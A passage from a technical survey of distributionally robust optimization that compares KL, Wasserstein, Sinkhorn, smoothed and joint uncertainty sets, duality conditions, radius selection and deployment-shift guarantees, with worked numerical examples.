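The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set how heavily moving and reweighting are penalized. When θ₁ is infinite, θ₂ is 1 and only reweighting is possible. When θ₂ is infinite, θ₁ is 1 and only moving is possible. The distance is multiplied by w, so the penalty for moving a point triples if the point ends up with three times its original probability.

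With the KL generator, the dual has a single variable:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \Big\{ \lambda r + \lambda\theta_2 \log\Big( \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \exp\Big(\frac{\tilde\ell_i}{\lambda\theta_2}\Big)\Big)\Big\}, \qquad \tilde\ell_i = \sup_z\,\big[\ell(\theta;z) - \lambda\theta_1 d(z,z_i)\big].$$

Each training point moves to where the loss minus the transport penalty is highest, as in the Wasserstein dual. The points then receive exponential weights, as in a KL set, but the weights depend on the penalised losses $\tilde\ell_i$.

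The next table applies this to the ten points, with loss x², squared distance, radius 0.04 and no limit on x.

| Set | θ₁ | θ₂ | Worst-case distribution | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | ∞ | 1 | 0.806 at 0, 0.194 at 1 | 0.194 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0.866 at 0, 0.134 at 1.327 | 0.235 |
| Moving only | 1 | ∞ | 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 1.632 | 0.266 |

Neither of the other two sets contains the worst-case distribution in the middle row, because its KL divergence from the data is infinite and producing it by transport alone would take a budget of 0.070.

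In the hospital example, with both constants set to 2, the joint cost of the shift is 2 × (1 + 0.311) = 2.62, however far apart the age groups are. A joint set of that radius lets every reading be off by at most 1.14 units, compared with 5.6 for the transport set. The best argument for combining the two kinds of set is that the trainer can allow for a large change in proportions without also allowing large changes in every case.

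Allowing both reweighting and moving requires choosing the ratio θ₁/θ₂, which sets how much KL divergence is equivalent to one unit of distance and therefore depends on the units of the inputs. The construction doesn't determine this ratio, so the trainer has to know which of the two errors is more likely or tune the ratio on data that resemble deployment.

The joint problem is about as hard to solve as the Wasserstein problem. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions and the transport cost is a norm, Blanchet and colleagues reformulate it as a finite convex problem. Their one numerical example uses an ordinary support vector machine on 32 points in the plane, with an adversary that cannot change labels. As the radius grew from 0 to 0.5, more points ended up on the wrong side of the boundary, and those farthest on the wrong side received the highest weights. They did not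 train a model against the set or measure accuracy on new data, so the example shows how the adversary moves and reweights points, but not whether the joint set produces better models.

### Testing a trained model

Stability evaluation uses the same cost to test a trained model. It fixes an unacceptable level of expected loss and finds the smallest radius at which the worst-case expected loss reaches that level. A model with a larger radius is more stable, since it takes a larger shift to raise its expected loss that far.

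The next table compares the two models from the section on transport, which have the same losses on the ten points. It gives the radius at which each model's expected loss reaches 0.5. Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because each column measures the size of a change differently.

| Model | Reweighting only | Moving only | Both (θ₁ = θ₂ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss x² | 0.511 | 0.153 | 0.219 |
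| Loss x², at most 1 | 0.511 | 0.400 | 0.683 |

Reweighting can't distinguish the models, but the second is much more stable under the other two tests. The joint test also shows which error matters more. For the first model, about three quarters of the radius goes to moving the point at x = 1 out to 1.67, and the rest goes to raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.18. Someone who knows this might look for more accurate measurements before collecting more examples of the rare case.

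### When the dual formula fails

These calculations all rely on the dual having the same value as the original problem. Blanchet and colleagues prove this when the possible cases and weights form a closed and bounded set, and note that it also holds when the reference distribution is discrete. They conjecture that the two values can differ without such conditions. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (Chen and Roth, 2026) confirms the conjecture with an example.

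Suppose the reference distribution covers all values v ≥ 1 and has a finite mean but an infinite mean square. Points cannot move, a weight of w carries a penalty of (w − 1)², and the weights must average 1 separately at each value v. The quantity to maximise is the average of v(w − 1), which is 0 for every permitted plan because of the condition on the weights. The dual replaces that condition with a second penalty of ψ(v) per unit of weight, where ψ is bounded. For values of v above the bound, the adversary gains by raising the weight, and the best choice adds (v − ψ(v))²/(4λ). This has an infinite average because v has an infinite mean square, so the dual value is infinite although the true maximum is 0.

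Chen and Roth then give conditions under which the two values agree even if cases and losses are unbounded. Their proof repairs a plan that slightly violates the constraints by mixing in a little of another plan. This requires some plan with a transport cost strictly below the radius. At almost every reference value, there must also be plans whose average weight is too high and others whose average weight is too low. Finally, the repair must not discard much of the loss, so high losses must not concentrate on events of vanishing probability.

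This gap becomes a concern when the reference is a continuous distribution fitted to the data and the weights must average 1 at every value. It does not arise when the reference distribution is the n training examples themselves.

### Moving first and reweighting second

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, join the two kinds of set in another way. They give each change its own limit and apply one after the other:

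$$D^{\varepsilon}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) = \min_{Q'} \big\{\, D_f(Q\,\|\,Q') \;:\; W_1(Q',\hat P) \le \varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

The adversary first moves the sample to a distribution Q′ within Wasserstein distance ε, and then reweights Q′ within an f-divergence radius r.

Liu and colleagues use the name KL for the divergence that the earlier table lists as Burg entropy, whose sets around a sample never contain a continuous distribution. Smoothing removes this restriction because Q′ may spread each training point over a small neighbourhood. They justify smoothing with an example in which the data are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. They construct a continuous loss for which the unsmoothed worst-case risk is certain to understate the true risk of some decision, at every sample size. With any ε above zero, the probability of such an error falls exponentially as the sample grows, provided the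 possible cases form a closed and bounded set.

The worst-case risk depends heavily on whether the adversary reweights or moves first. On the ten points with x limited to 5, an ordinary KL set of radius 0.044 gives a worst-case risk of 0.2, and an order-1 Wasserstein set of radius 0.02 gives 0.22. Combining the two gives 0.32 if the adversary reweights first and 1.04 if it moves first. Moving first lets the adversary use the transport budget to send probability 0.005 from x = 1 to x = 5, and reweighting then raises that to about 0.038 without using more of the budget. The joint cost of Blanchet and colleagues prevents this because it counts distance after reweighting.

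The dual for the smoothed set makes the reason visible:

$$\min_{\lambda,\gamma\ge0,\;\eta}\Big\{ \eta + \lambda r + \gamma\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big) - \gamma\, d(z,z_i)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The transport penalty is outside f*, which grows exponentially for an ordinary KL set, so a high loss at a distant point can easily outweigh the penalty. The joint dual subtracts the penalty from the loss before taking the exponential. If the growth constant is finite, the smoothed dual also needs the earlier constraint on the highest loss anywhere. Liu and colleagues show that a trainer can solve the problem to any accuracy if there is an efficient way to find the highest loss within a given distance of each training point, which adversarial training also needs.

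The smoothing can also use the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which is at most ε when some transport plan moves all but a share ε of the probability by no more than ε. The remaining share may go anywhere. With this smoothing, the worst-case risk around a sample is the same whether or not the divergence may add unseen points. Absolute continuity with respect to the sample therefore doesn't restrict the set, since the adversary can first move a small share of the probability anywhere.

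### Sinkhorn sets

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a different complaint about Wasserstein sets, namely that the worst case has at most n + 1 points and is hard to compute. The Sinkhorn distance adds a penalty to the transport cost:

$$\mathcal W_\varepsilon(\hat P, Q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c(\hat z,z)] + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\hat P\otimes\nu).$$

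Here γ is a transport plan and ν is the blurring measure, which the trainer chooses. In the plan $\hat P\otimes\nu$, destinations follow ν regardless of the starting point. The penalty is infinite if γ sends probability where ν has none.

This set is a KL-type set in disguise. Let $\gamma_i$ be the distribution of destinations for training point $z_i$. Its contribution to the distance is the average of $c(z_i,z) + \varepsilon\log(\gamma_i(z)/\nu(z))$. Writing the transport cost as $-\varepsilon \log e^{-c/\varepsilon}$ merges the two terms into one logarithm, so the contribution equals $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\|K_i)$ plus a constant that does not depend on $\gamma_i$, where

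$$K_i(z) \propto e^{-c(z_i,z)/\varepsilon}\,\nu(z).$$

$K_i$ is a blurred copy of the training point. The Sinkhorn set therefore contains the distributions $Q = \frac1n\sum_i \gamma_i$ for which

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\,\|\,K_i) \le \bar r ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the original radius after the constants have moved to the right-hand side. At $\bar r = 0$, only the blurred sample remains.

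With squared distance, ε = 0.02 and ν uniform over the whole line, each of the ten points becomes a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The expected loss under this blurred sample is 0.11. At $\bar r = 0.04$ the worst-case risk is 0.279, slightly above the 0.266 for the corresponding Wasserstein set. As ε shrinks to zero, the dual approaches the Wasserstein dual in which mass can move only to points in the support of ν.

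That restriction decides which inputs are reachable. The next table changes only ν.

| Blurring measure ν | Reachable inputs | Limit on the risk at large radii |
|---|---|---|
| The training points | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 5 | All numbers from 0 to 5 | 25 |
| Even over the whole line | All numbers | None |

The set in the first row is support-preserving, although its definition includes a transport cost. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a ν that is easy to sample from and gives probability to everything the true distribution does. This advice is reasonable if the true distribution is known to be continuous, but it is harder to follow for photographs, because the trainer has to decide in advance which images are possible.

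Sinkhorn sets also do less reweighting than their KL form suggests. Every training point keeps its own share of 1/n, and the adversary can only redistribute that share around $K_i$. In the framework of Blanchet and colleagues, this means the weights must average 1 for each training point separately. If they only have to average 1 overall, the result is a single KL set of radius $\bar r/\varepsilon$ around the whole blurred sample. Wang and colleagues prove that the risk over this larger set is an upper bound on the Sinkhorn risk, and the bound can be loose. On the ten points, where that radius is 2, the bound is 1.05 and the Sinkhorn risk is 0.279, because the adversary in the larger set shifts almost 90% of the probability to the bell curve around x = 1. A Sinkhorn set therefore needs as large a radius as a Wasserstein set to include a subpopulation shift such as the hospital's.

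The computational advantage is that the dual replaces the search for each point's worst destination with an average:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda\bar r + \frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim K_i}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;z)/(\lambda\varepsilon)}\big]\Big\}.$$

A trainer can estimate the average from random draws for almost any loss, including losses with many peaks. Taking the logarithm biases the estimated gradients, but Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that controls the bias and uses close to the fewest draws possible. The average is hard to estimate when ε is small. In the example with $\bar r = 0.04$, the worst case moves the bell curve from x = 1 to about 1.62, six standard deviations out. Fewer than one draw in a billion from the original curve lands that far out, so any practical sample would miss the cases that matter and understate the risk. A larger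 ε avoids this but blurs the data more. Wang and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation, and report better results on new data than with Wasserstein and KL sets in inventory, investment and classification problems.

### Generative models as the reference

Adding random noise to a photograph does not produce another realistic photograph, so a generative model can replace the blur. One example is a diffusion model, which learns from real images to turn random noise into new ones. The trainer can use the model's output distribution G as the blurring measure, or center a KL set on G. In the second case, the worst-case distribution gives each generated image a weight proportional to exp(loss/λ), the same formula as for recorded examples.

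Such a set can contain images that nobody recorded, and these are likely to be more plausible than the ones an adversary finds by changing pixels. But the set is support-preserving relative to the generator G. If G was trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, it may never produce a cartoon, and then increasing the radius won't add cartoons to the set. If G was trained on a larger collection that includes cartoons, the set can contain them, but the information about cartoons came from that collection.

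Many generators add random noise to every pixel, which gives every possible image a positive probability density. In principle, a KL set around such a generator can then include distributions that contain cartoons. Suppose one generated image in a million is a cartoon. A distribution with 5% cartoons can have a KL divergence of only 0.49 from G, so a moderate radius includes it. But training uses a finite sample, and a sample of 10,000 generated images contains no cartoon 99% of the time. The computed worst case then only reweights images of cats and dogs, and its risk cannot exceed the highest loss among them.

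Moving a recorded input also requires an assumption about how far its label remains valid. A model that generates an image for the label "cat" supplies the label with the image, but this only helps if the model is reliable. If it draws a dog instead, a good classifier has a high loss on the image, so generated examples could cause the same damage that Zhai and colleagues found from mislabelled training examples. A trainer can reduce this damage by limiting the weights or checking the highest-loss images by hand.

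## Does the uncertainty set have to contain the deployment distribution?

If an uncertainty set contains the deployment distribution Q, the worst-case risk of every model is at least its expected loss under Q. The usual advice, given in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022), is therefore to make the set large enough to contain Q, so that the upper bound holds, but not so large that the bound is far above the true loss.

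This shows that containment is enough, but not that it is necessary. If deployment cases come from the same distribution P as the training examples, a much smaller set can give a valid bound. After a real shift, the bound's validity depends on how close the set comes to the deployment distribution Q.

### Confidence regions on finitely many outcomes

Suppose that a case can take only k different values and the trainer has n observations. Love and Bayraksan, following Ben-Tal and colleagues, choose the radius of a divergence set as

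$$r = \frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{k-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where the last factor is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For large n, the set contains the true distribution with probability of about 1 − α.

The formula comes from the shape of the generator near 1. With enough data, every observed share $\hat p_i$ is close to the true probability $p_i$, so the ratios $p_i/\hat p_i$ are close to 1 and f behaves like a parabola there. The linear term cancels because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

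$$D_f(P\,\|\,\hat P) \approx \frac{f''(1)}{2}\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}.$$

The sum multiplied by n is the statistic of the standard chi-square test for categorical data, and its distribution for large n does not depend on P. All divergences with a smooth generator therefore give nearly the same region, up to the factor f″(1). The variation distance has no such formula because |t − 1| has a kink at 1.

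The radius of 1.107 in Love and Bayraksan's electricity problem comes from this calculation. Six scenarios give five degrees of freedom and a 95% quantile of 11.07, and five observations give a divisor of 10. The ten points take only two values, so their quantile is 3.841. Their divisor is 20, which gives a radius of 0.192 for KL or Burg entropy.

The radius grows with the number of possible outcomes. With 10,000 observations, it is 0.0002 for two outcomes and 0.054 for 1,000. The approximation assumes that the sample includes every possible outcome. If the sample misses one, a support-preserving set excludes the true distribution at any radius.

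### The threshold for continuous data

With continuous data, hardly any value occurs twice, and the confidence region breaks down completely. Recall that every continuous distribution Q has the same divergence from the sample, the largest possible value:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,\hat P) = f(0) + c_f .$$

This is the maximum. Because f is convex, the slope of the line from (0, f(0)) to (t, f(t)) rises towards $c_f$ as t grows, so f(t) ≤ f(0) + $c_f t$. Applying this bound to each training point and adding $c_f$ times the probability outside the support gives a total of at most f(0) + $c_f$.

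An uncertainty set contains no continuous distribution if its radius is below this threshold, and every distribution otherwise. The threshold is 2 for the variation and Hellinger distances and infinite for the other divergences in the earlier table. Liu and colleagues conclude that the usual containment guarantee applies only to discrete distributions unless the set contains every distribution.

Some populations fall between these cases. Suppose 60% of days are dry, rainfall on the others has a continuous distribution, and exactly 60% of the days in the sample are dry. The divergence is then 0.4 times the threshold. A total variation set of that size contains the population, but it also lets the adversary put 40% of the probability on any amount of rain.

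One remedy is to centre the set on a smooth density fitted to the data. The trainer must then estimate how far the fitted density is from the true one. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calls this estimation statistically challenging and shows that the trainer can avoid it.

### Guarantees without containment

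Lam simulated a newsvendor who orders 30 units when demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, cut off at 50 and rounded to one of k values. In each of 1,000 repetitions he drew 30 observations, built the 95% Burg entropy set, and computed the lowest and highest expected loss over the set. This range should contain the true expected loss about 95% of the time. It did in 99.6% of repetitions for k = 5 and in practically all for k of 10 or more, so the sets were much larger than necessary.

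The k − 1 degrees of freedom allow for errors in k − 1 separate probabilities, but the newsvendor needs only one number, the expected loss. When Lam used the quantile for one degree of freedom instead, the range contained the true value in about 94% to 95% of repetitions. For k = 20 and n = 30, this reduces the radius from 0.502 to 0.064.

He then drew demand from the continuous distribution and restricted the set to reweightings of the observed values, so the set could never contain the true distribution. The range still contained the true expected loss in 91.9% of repetitions with 20 observations and in 94.4% with 80.

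The uncertainty set only needs to contain some distribution with the true expected loss. The expected losses over the set fill the interval from the lowest to the highest, so the true value lies in that interval exactly when some reweighting of the sample in the set attains it. Empirical likelihood theory, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in the 1980s, gives the probability that such a reweighting exists within a given radius.

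The earlier population, with probability 0.9 at x = 0, 0.09 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 5, has an expected loss of 0.34. The reweighting set with radius 0.192 excludes this population because none of the ten points is at x = 5. But the set does contain the distribution with weight 0.34 at x = 1, which has the same expected loss, and the set's worst-case risk of 0.372 is above the population's expected loss.

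However, ten points are too few to rely on this. If the rare value were x = 10, the expected loss would be 1.09, which no reweighting of the ten points can reach. Lam's guarantee holds only as n grows, when the sample almost certainly includes such values.

For small radii, the worst-case risk has a simple form. Under the parabola approximation, the adversary shifts weight in proportion to how far each loss lies above the average, which gives

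$$\max_{q}\,\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;\approx\; \bar\ell + \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2r}{f''(1)}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation over the sample. With the radius for one degree of freedom, the second term is $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, the margin of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, develop this link to empirical likelihood for f-divergences generally.

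When the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the worst-case risk is too, but the standard deviation may not be. Minimizing the worst-case risk over the uncertainty set is therefore easier than adding the margin to the average loss directly, and it gives nearly the same margin.

### The cost of choosing a model

A set that contains P gives a bound for every model at once, while Lam's smaller set gives a bound only for one model chosen in advance. To cover a class of models, Lam replaces the chi-square quantile with the quantile of the largest of a set of related chi-square variables, one for each model.

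For a class with one parameter, he approximates the new quantile u by solving

$$\Pr(\chi^2_1 \ge u) + \frac{T}{\pi}\,e^{-u/2} = \alpha,$$

where T measures how much the standardised loss changes as the parameter runs through its range. If all models have the same standardised loss, T is 0 and u is the usual 3.84. For T = 3, u is 6.4 and the margin grows by 29%. For T = 30, u is 10.5 and the margin grows by 66%.

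The margin therefore grows slowly in this simple case, but Lam's theorem requires a model class simple enough for a version of the central limit theorem to hold for all its models at once, and large neural networks may not meet this condition. Liu and colleagues note that small sets in general need conditions on the model class similar to those for ordinary training. Their smoothed KL sets, described earlier, avoid these conditions by also letting the adversary move points.

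### Wasserstein radii

Wasserstein sets can contain a continuous P at a finite radius, but the radius needed for this shrinks slowly. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for order 1 in d dimensions, with d above 2:

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P,\hat P) > r\big) \le C\,e^{-c\,n\,r^d},$$

for r up to 1, where C and c depend on P and d. To keep this probability at α, the radius must be $(\log(C/\alpha)/(cn))^{1/d}$, which is the $n^{-1/d}$ rate that Staib and Jegelka cite.

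This rate is unavoidable if P is continuous, because the probability at the n training points has to spread over the whole region where cases occur. Balls of radius s around the points cover a volume proportional to $n s^d$, so most of the region lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ or more from every training point.

Here, too, the trainer does not need the set to contain the deployment distribution. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen require it to contain some distribution under which the population's best parameter is optimal. For example, if a model predicts a single number under squared error, the best prediction is the mean. The ten points have mean 0.1 and the earlier population has mean 0.14. Shifting every point by 0.04 gives a distribution with the right mean, so an order-2 set of radius 0.04 is enough. Containing the population itself takes a radius of 0.4, because probability 0.01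 has to move from x = 1 to x = 5. In any fixed number of dimensions, the gap between the sample mean and the population mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the radius needed to include a distribution with the right mean.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results for other settings. A 2019 result gave the rate $1/\sqrt n$ for linear models, which reduce each input to a single number, and a 2023 paper by Rui Gao gave finite-sample guarantees that don't depend on the dimension. Li and colleagues object that most of these guarantees need a radius that shrinks to zero as n grows. Such sets protect against overfitting, but not against a shift of fixed size.

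### The error after a shift

Li and colleagues bound the deployment error directly. Let θ̂ be the model trained against an order-1 Wasserstein set of radius r around the sample, and let $U_r(P)$ be the set with the same radius around P. Write $m_P$ and $m_Q$ for the lowest expected losses that any model in the class achieves under P and Q, and $\theta_P$ for the model that achieves $m_P$. If the loss is bounded, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and cases lie in a bounded region, then with high probability

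$$R_Q(\hat\theta) - m_Q \;\le\; L\,W_1\big(Q,\,U_r(P)\big) \;+\; \Big[\max_{Q'\in U_r(P)} R_{Q'}(\theta_P) - m_P\Big] \;+\; (m_P-m_Q) \;+\; \text{sampling error}.$$

The left side is the trained model's excess loss over the best model for deployment. The first term on the right is L times the distance from the set to the deployment distribution Q, so it is 0 if the set contains Q. The second term, the penalty, is the amount by which the worst-case risk of $\theta_P$ exceeds its ordinary expected loss, and it grows with the radius r. The last two terms do not depend on r.

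The proof has three steps.

1. Take the member of $U_r(P)$ closest to Q. The expected loss of θ̂ under this member is at most its worst-case risk. Moving from there to Q adds at most L per unit of distance.
2. The worst-case risk of θ̂ is at most that of $\theta_P$ plus sampling error, because θ̂ minimises the worst-case risk around the sample.
3. By definition, the worst-case risk of $\theta_P$ equals $m_P$ plus the penalty. Subtracting $m_Q$ gives the bound.

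The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension because the proof compares the worst-case risks around P and around the sample without requiring the two distributions to be close. The dual formula reduces each worst-case risk to an average with one extra variable, λ, which never has to exceed L.

The bound's constants are large. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and L times the largest distance between two cases is 1, one part of the sampling error is 72/√n, or 0.72 with 10,000 examples. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing radii than for certifying a model.

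The next table shows that comparison for a shift of size $W_1(P,Q) = 0.4$ with $L = 1$, assuming that the loss of $\theta_P$ can rise by at most 0.25 per unit of distance, so the penalty is $0.25r$. The last column is for a set that can get no closer than 0.3 to $Q$, with the same penalty.

| Radius | L × distance to Q | Penalty | Sum | Sum if the set stays 0.3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
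| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The sum is lowest at r = 0.4, where the set just reaches Q. This holds in general for Wasserstein sets of order 1, because each unit of radius removes L from the first term and adds at most L to the penalty until the set reaches Q. After that, only the penalty changes.

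### Sets that cannot reach the deployment distribution

In the last column of the table, the set cannot contain Q at any radius. Enlarging it past a radius of 0.1 brings it no closer to Q but keeps increasing the penalty, so the best choice is a small radius that leaves most of the shift uncovered.

Li and colleagues prove their bound only for Wasserstein sets, but the first and third steps of the proof do not depend on the shape of the set. They apply equally to a support-preserving set around P, although its sampling error would need a separate proof. Let S be the support of P. The closest that any distribution on S can come to Q is to move each deployment case to the nearest point of S, so the first term is at least

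$$L\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\,d(z,S)\,\big].$$

If S contains only 0 and 1, the distribution with weight 0.1 at x = 1.2 has a minimum distance of 0.02, and the one with weight 0.1 at x = 5 has a minimum distance of 0.4. The first term can therefore be small even when the set excludes Q, if unseen cases lie close to possible ones and the loss changes gradually. The minimum distance is 0 if every case possible under Q is also possible under P, as Duchi and Namkoong's population ball requires. These are upper bounds, so a large value does not prove that the model will fail.

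### When a larger radius changes nothing

A set that contains the deployment distribution Q does not necessarily lead to a better model either. Li and colleagues give an example in which a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and every training case is at z = 1. Empirical risk minimization chooses θ = 1, and so does training against a Wasserstein set of any radius below 1. If deployment moves every case to z = 1.4, a set of radius 0.4 contains Q, but both methods still have a deployment loss of 0.4.

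The bound improved in the table because the loss of $\theta_P$ was assumed to be less steep than the steepest in the class. In this example $\theta_P$ has the steepest loss, so the penalty rises as fast as the first term falls.

The newsvendor problem has the same difficulty. The loss rises at the same maximum rate for every order quantity, so an order-1 set adds the same amount to every decision's expected loss without changing the choice. Li and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and for their newsvendor simulations they use a smaller set containing only normal distributions with a shifted mean. The simulations therefore test the idea behind the bound, but not the sets in the theorem.

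### What a trainer must know to choose the radius

The best radius in the bound is $W_1(P,Q)$, but training data contain no information about Q. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the trainer knows either the size of the shift or its direction.

If the size of the shift is known, the trainer can use it as the radius. In the simulation, a newsvendor orders two products with an average demand of 50 each, and each unit short costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The researchers shifted average demand by a known distance in 500 random directions. Robust training led to larger orders of the second product, which reduced losses considerably when demand for that product rose but increased them in some cases when demand for the first product rose. Overall, the advantage over ordinary training grew with the size of the shift.

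If only the direction is known, the trainer has to guess the size, and the set still covers every direction. Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, a method in which the trainer sets an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius. It finds the model with the smallest k for which

$$R_{Q'}(\theta) \le \tau + k\,W_1(Q',\hat P) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q'.$$

In the corresponding bound, the first term is k times the whole size of the shift, with k at most L, and the penalty is the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average training loss. The first term reaches 0 only if k does, but it grows more slowly if the shift is larger than expected. This bound can therefore be the lower of the two when the trainer greatly underestimates the shift.

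Li and colleagues tested wrong guesses about the size of a demand shift on a stock problem with ten shops. Each shop orders stock before demand is known, and can later receive goods from other shops or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand rose in a known direction. When the guess was too low, robust satisficing and the Wasserstein set both generally led to lower costs than ordinary training, and robust satisficing did better than the Wasserstein set when the guess was far too low.

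The effect of guessing too high depended on the price of early stock. At 5 per unit, the Wasserstein set led to so much early ordering that costs were substantially higher than with ordinary training. At 20 per unit, it led to more cautious ordering, and costs could be lower than with robust satisficing.

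## Which deployment shifts each kind of set can represent

A larger radius helps only while it brings the uncertainty set closer to the deployment distribution, and for some shifts no radius brings it closer. Four shifts of the ten-point example show how much this depends on the kind of set. In the first three, each data point is just a number x. The fourth also needs labels, so the nine points at 0 again have label A and the point at 1 has label B.

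| Shift | Deployment distribution | KL | Total variation | Wasserstein, order 1 | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 at 0, 0.5 at 1 | 0.511 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.355 |
| Small move | 0.9 at 0.2, 0.1 at 1.2 | ∞ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Outlier | 0.9 at 0, 0.1 at 5 | ∞ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.141 |
| Changed label | The point at 1 has label A instead of B | ∞ | 0.1 | 0.1κ | 0.141 |

κ is again the distance at which moving an input counts as much as changing its label. The MMD uses the same Gaussian kernel as before, and in the last row the kernel assigns a similarity of 0 to two cases with different labels.

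The KL divergence is finite only for equal weights, because each of the other shifts produces a case that has probability 0 under the reference distribution.

Total variation measures how much probability has left its original location. The small move relocates all of the probability, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, even though this move raises the expected loss x² less than equal weights or the outlier does.

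The order-1 Wasserstein distance here is the share of probability mass that moves times the distance it travels. It is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the small move, 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for equal weights and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the outlier. Equal weights and the outlier tie only under order 1. Under order infinity, the distance is 0.2 for the small move, 1 for equal weights and 4 for the outlier.

If a share u of the probability moves a distance s from one point to another, the MMD is u√(2 − 2exp(−s²/2)). This is close to u·s for short moves and never exceeds 1.41u. The outlier shift is therefore the closest of the three shifts without labels, because it moves only a tenth of the probability. The equal-weights shift is the farthest.

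### The price of containing a shift

If a shift is at a finite distance, a set of that radius contains it, but the set may also contain many other distributions. To measure this, the next table gives the worst-case risk at the smallest radius that contains each shift, for the model with loss x² and x limited to [0, 5]. The MMD column gives lower bounds, calculated by contaminating the sample with points at x = 5.

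| Shift | Loss after the shift | KL | Total variation | Wasserstein, order 1 | Wasserstein, order ∞ | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | at least 6.4 |
| Small move | 0.18 | no radius | 25 | 1.3 | 0.18 | at least 3.3 |
| Outlier | 2.5 | no radius | 2.6 | 2.5 | 16.9 | at least 2.6 |

A set describes a shift well if the worst-case risk over the set is close to the loss after the shift. The KL set does this for the shift to equal weights, the order-infinity set for the small move, and the order-1 set for the outlier. A set large enough to contain one of the other shifts still gives a valid guarantee, but the guarantee may be too loose to help. A total variation set has to contain every distribution to include the small move, and an order-infinity set has to let all ten points move by 4 to include the outlier.

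In the changed-label example, a classifier that switches from A to B at x = 0.5 has an error of 0.1 after the shift. A total variation set of radius 0.1 gives the same worst-case error. An order-1 Wasserstein set of that radius with κ = 1 gives 0.2, because the adversary can also move a fifth of the probability from x = 0 across the class boundary. If κ is 0.5 or less and the radius is just large enough to contain the changed label, the worst-case error is 0.1 again. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) suggests choosing κ, the weight on label changes relative to input changes, from domain knowledge or by cross-validation. If the adversary may change only the inputs, as in one version of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), κ is infinite and no radius contains the changed label.

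A Wasserstein ball needs a larger radius to include a reweighting of groups when the groups are farther apart. Suppose the two points become clusters 100 apart. The equal-weight distribution still has a KL divergence of 0.511, but its order-1 Wasserstein distance is now 0.4 × 100 = 40. A Wasserstein ball of that radius also contains the distribution in which every input has moved by 40. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that a subpopulation shift can put the deployment distribution far from the training data in standard distances, so small balls exclude it.

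The joint cost of Blanchet and colleagues avoids this problem, as it did in the hospital example. With both of its constants set to 2, the shift to equal weights has a joint cost of 1.02, however far apart the clusters are.

Transport with fixed labels also cannot change the overall share of each label, because it only moves inputs. If one cluster has label A and the other label B, giving them equal weight changes those shares. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that the distance is then infinite. A subpopulation shift between groups with different label proportions therefore lies outside every fixed-label transport set.

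Some support-expanding sets miss a shift because they cannot remove enough probability from an observed point. Every distribution in a contamination set keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of each observed weight. The outlier shift removes all weight from x = 1, so the set contains it only at ε = 1, where it contains every distribution. Burg entropy sets exclude the outlier shift at every finite radius because it leaves no weight on x = 1. They contain the shift to equal weights once the radius reaches 0.368.

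### Small moves in the population

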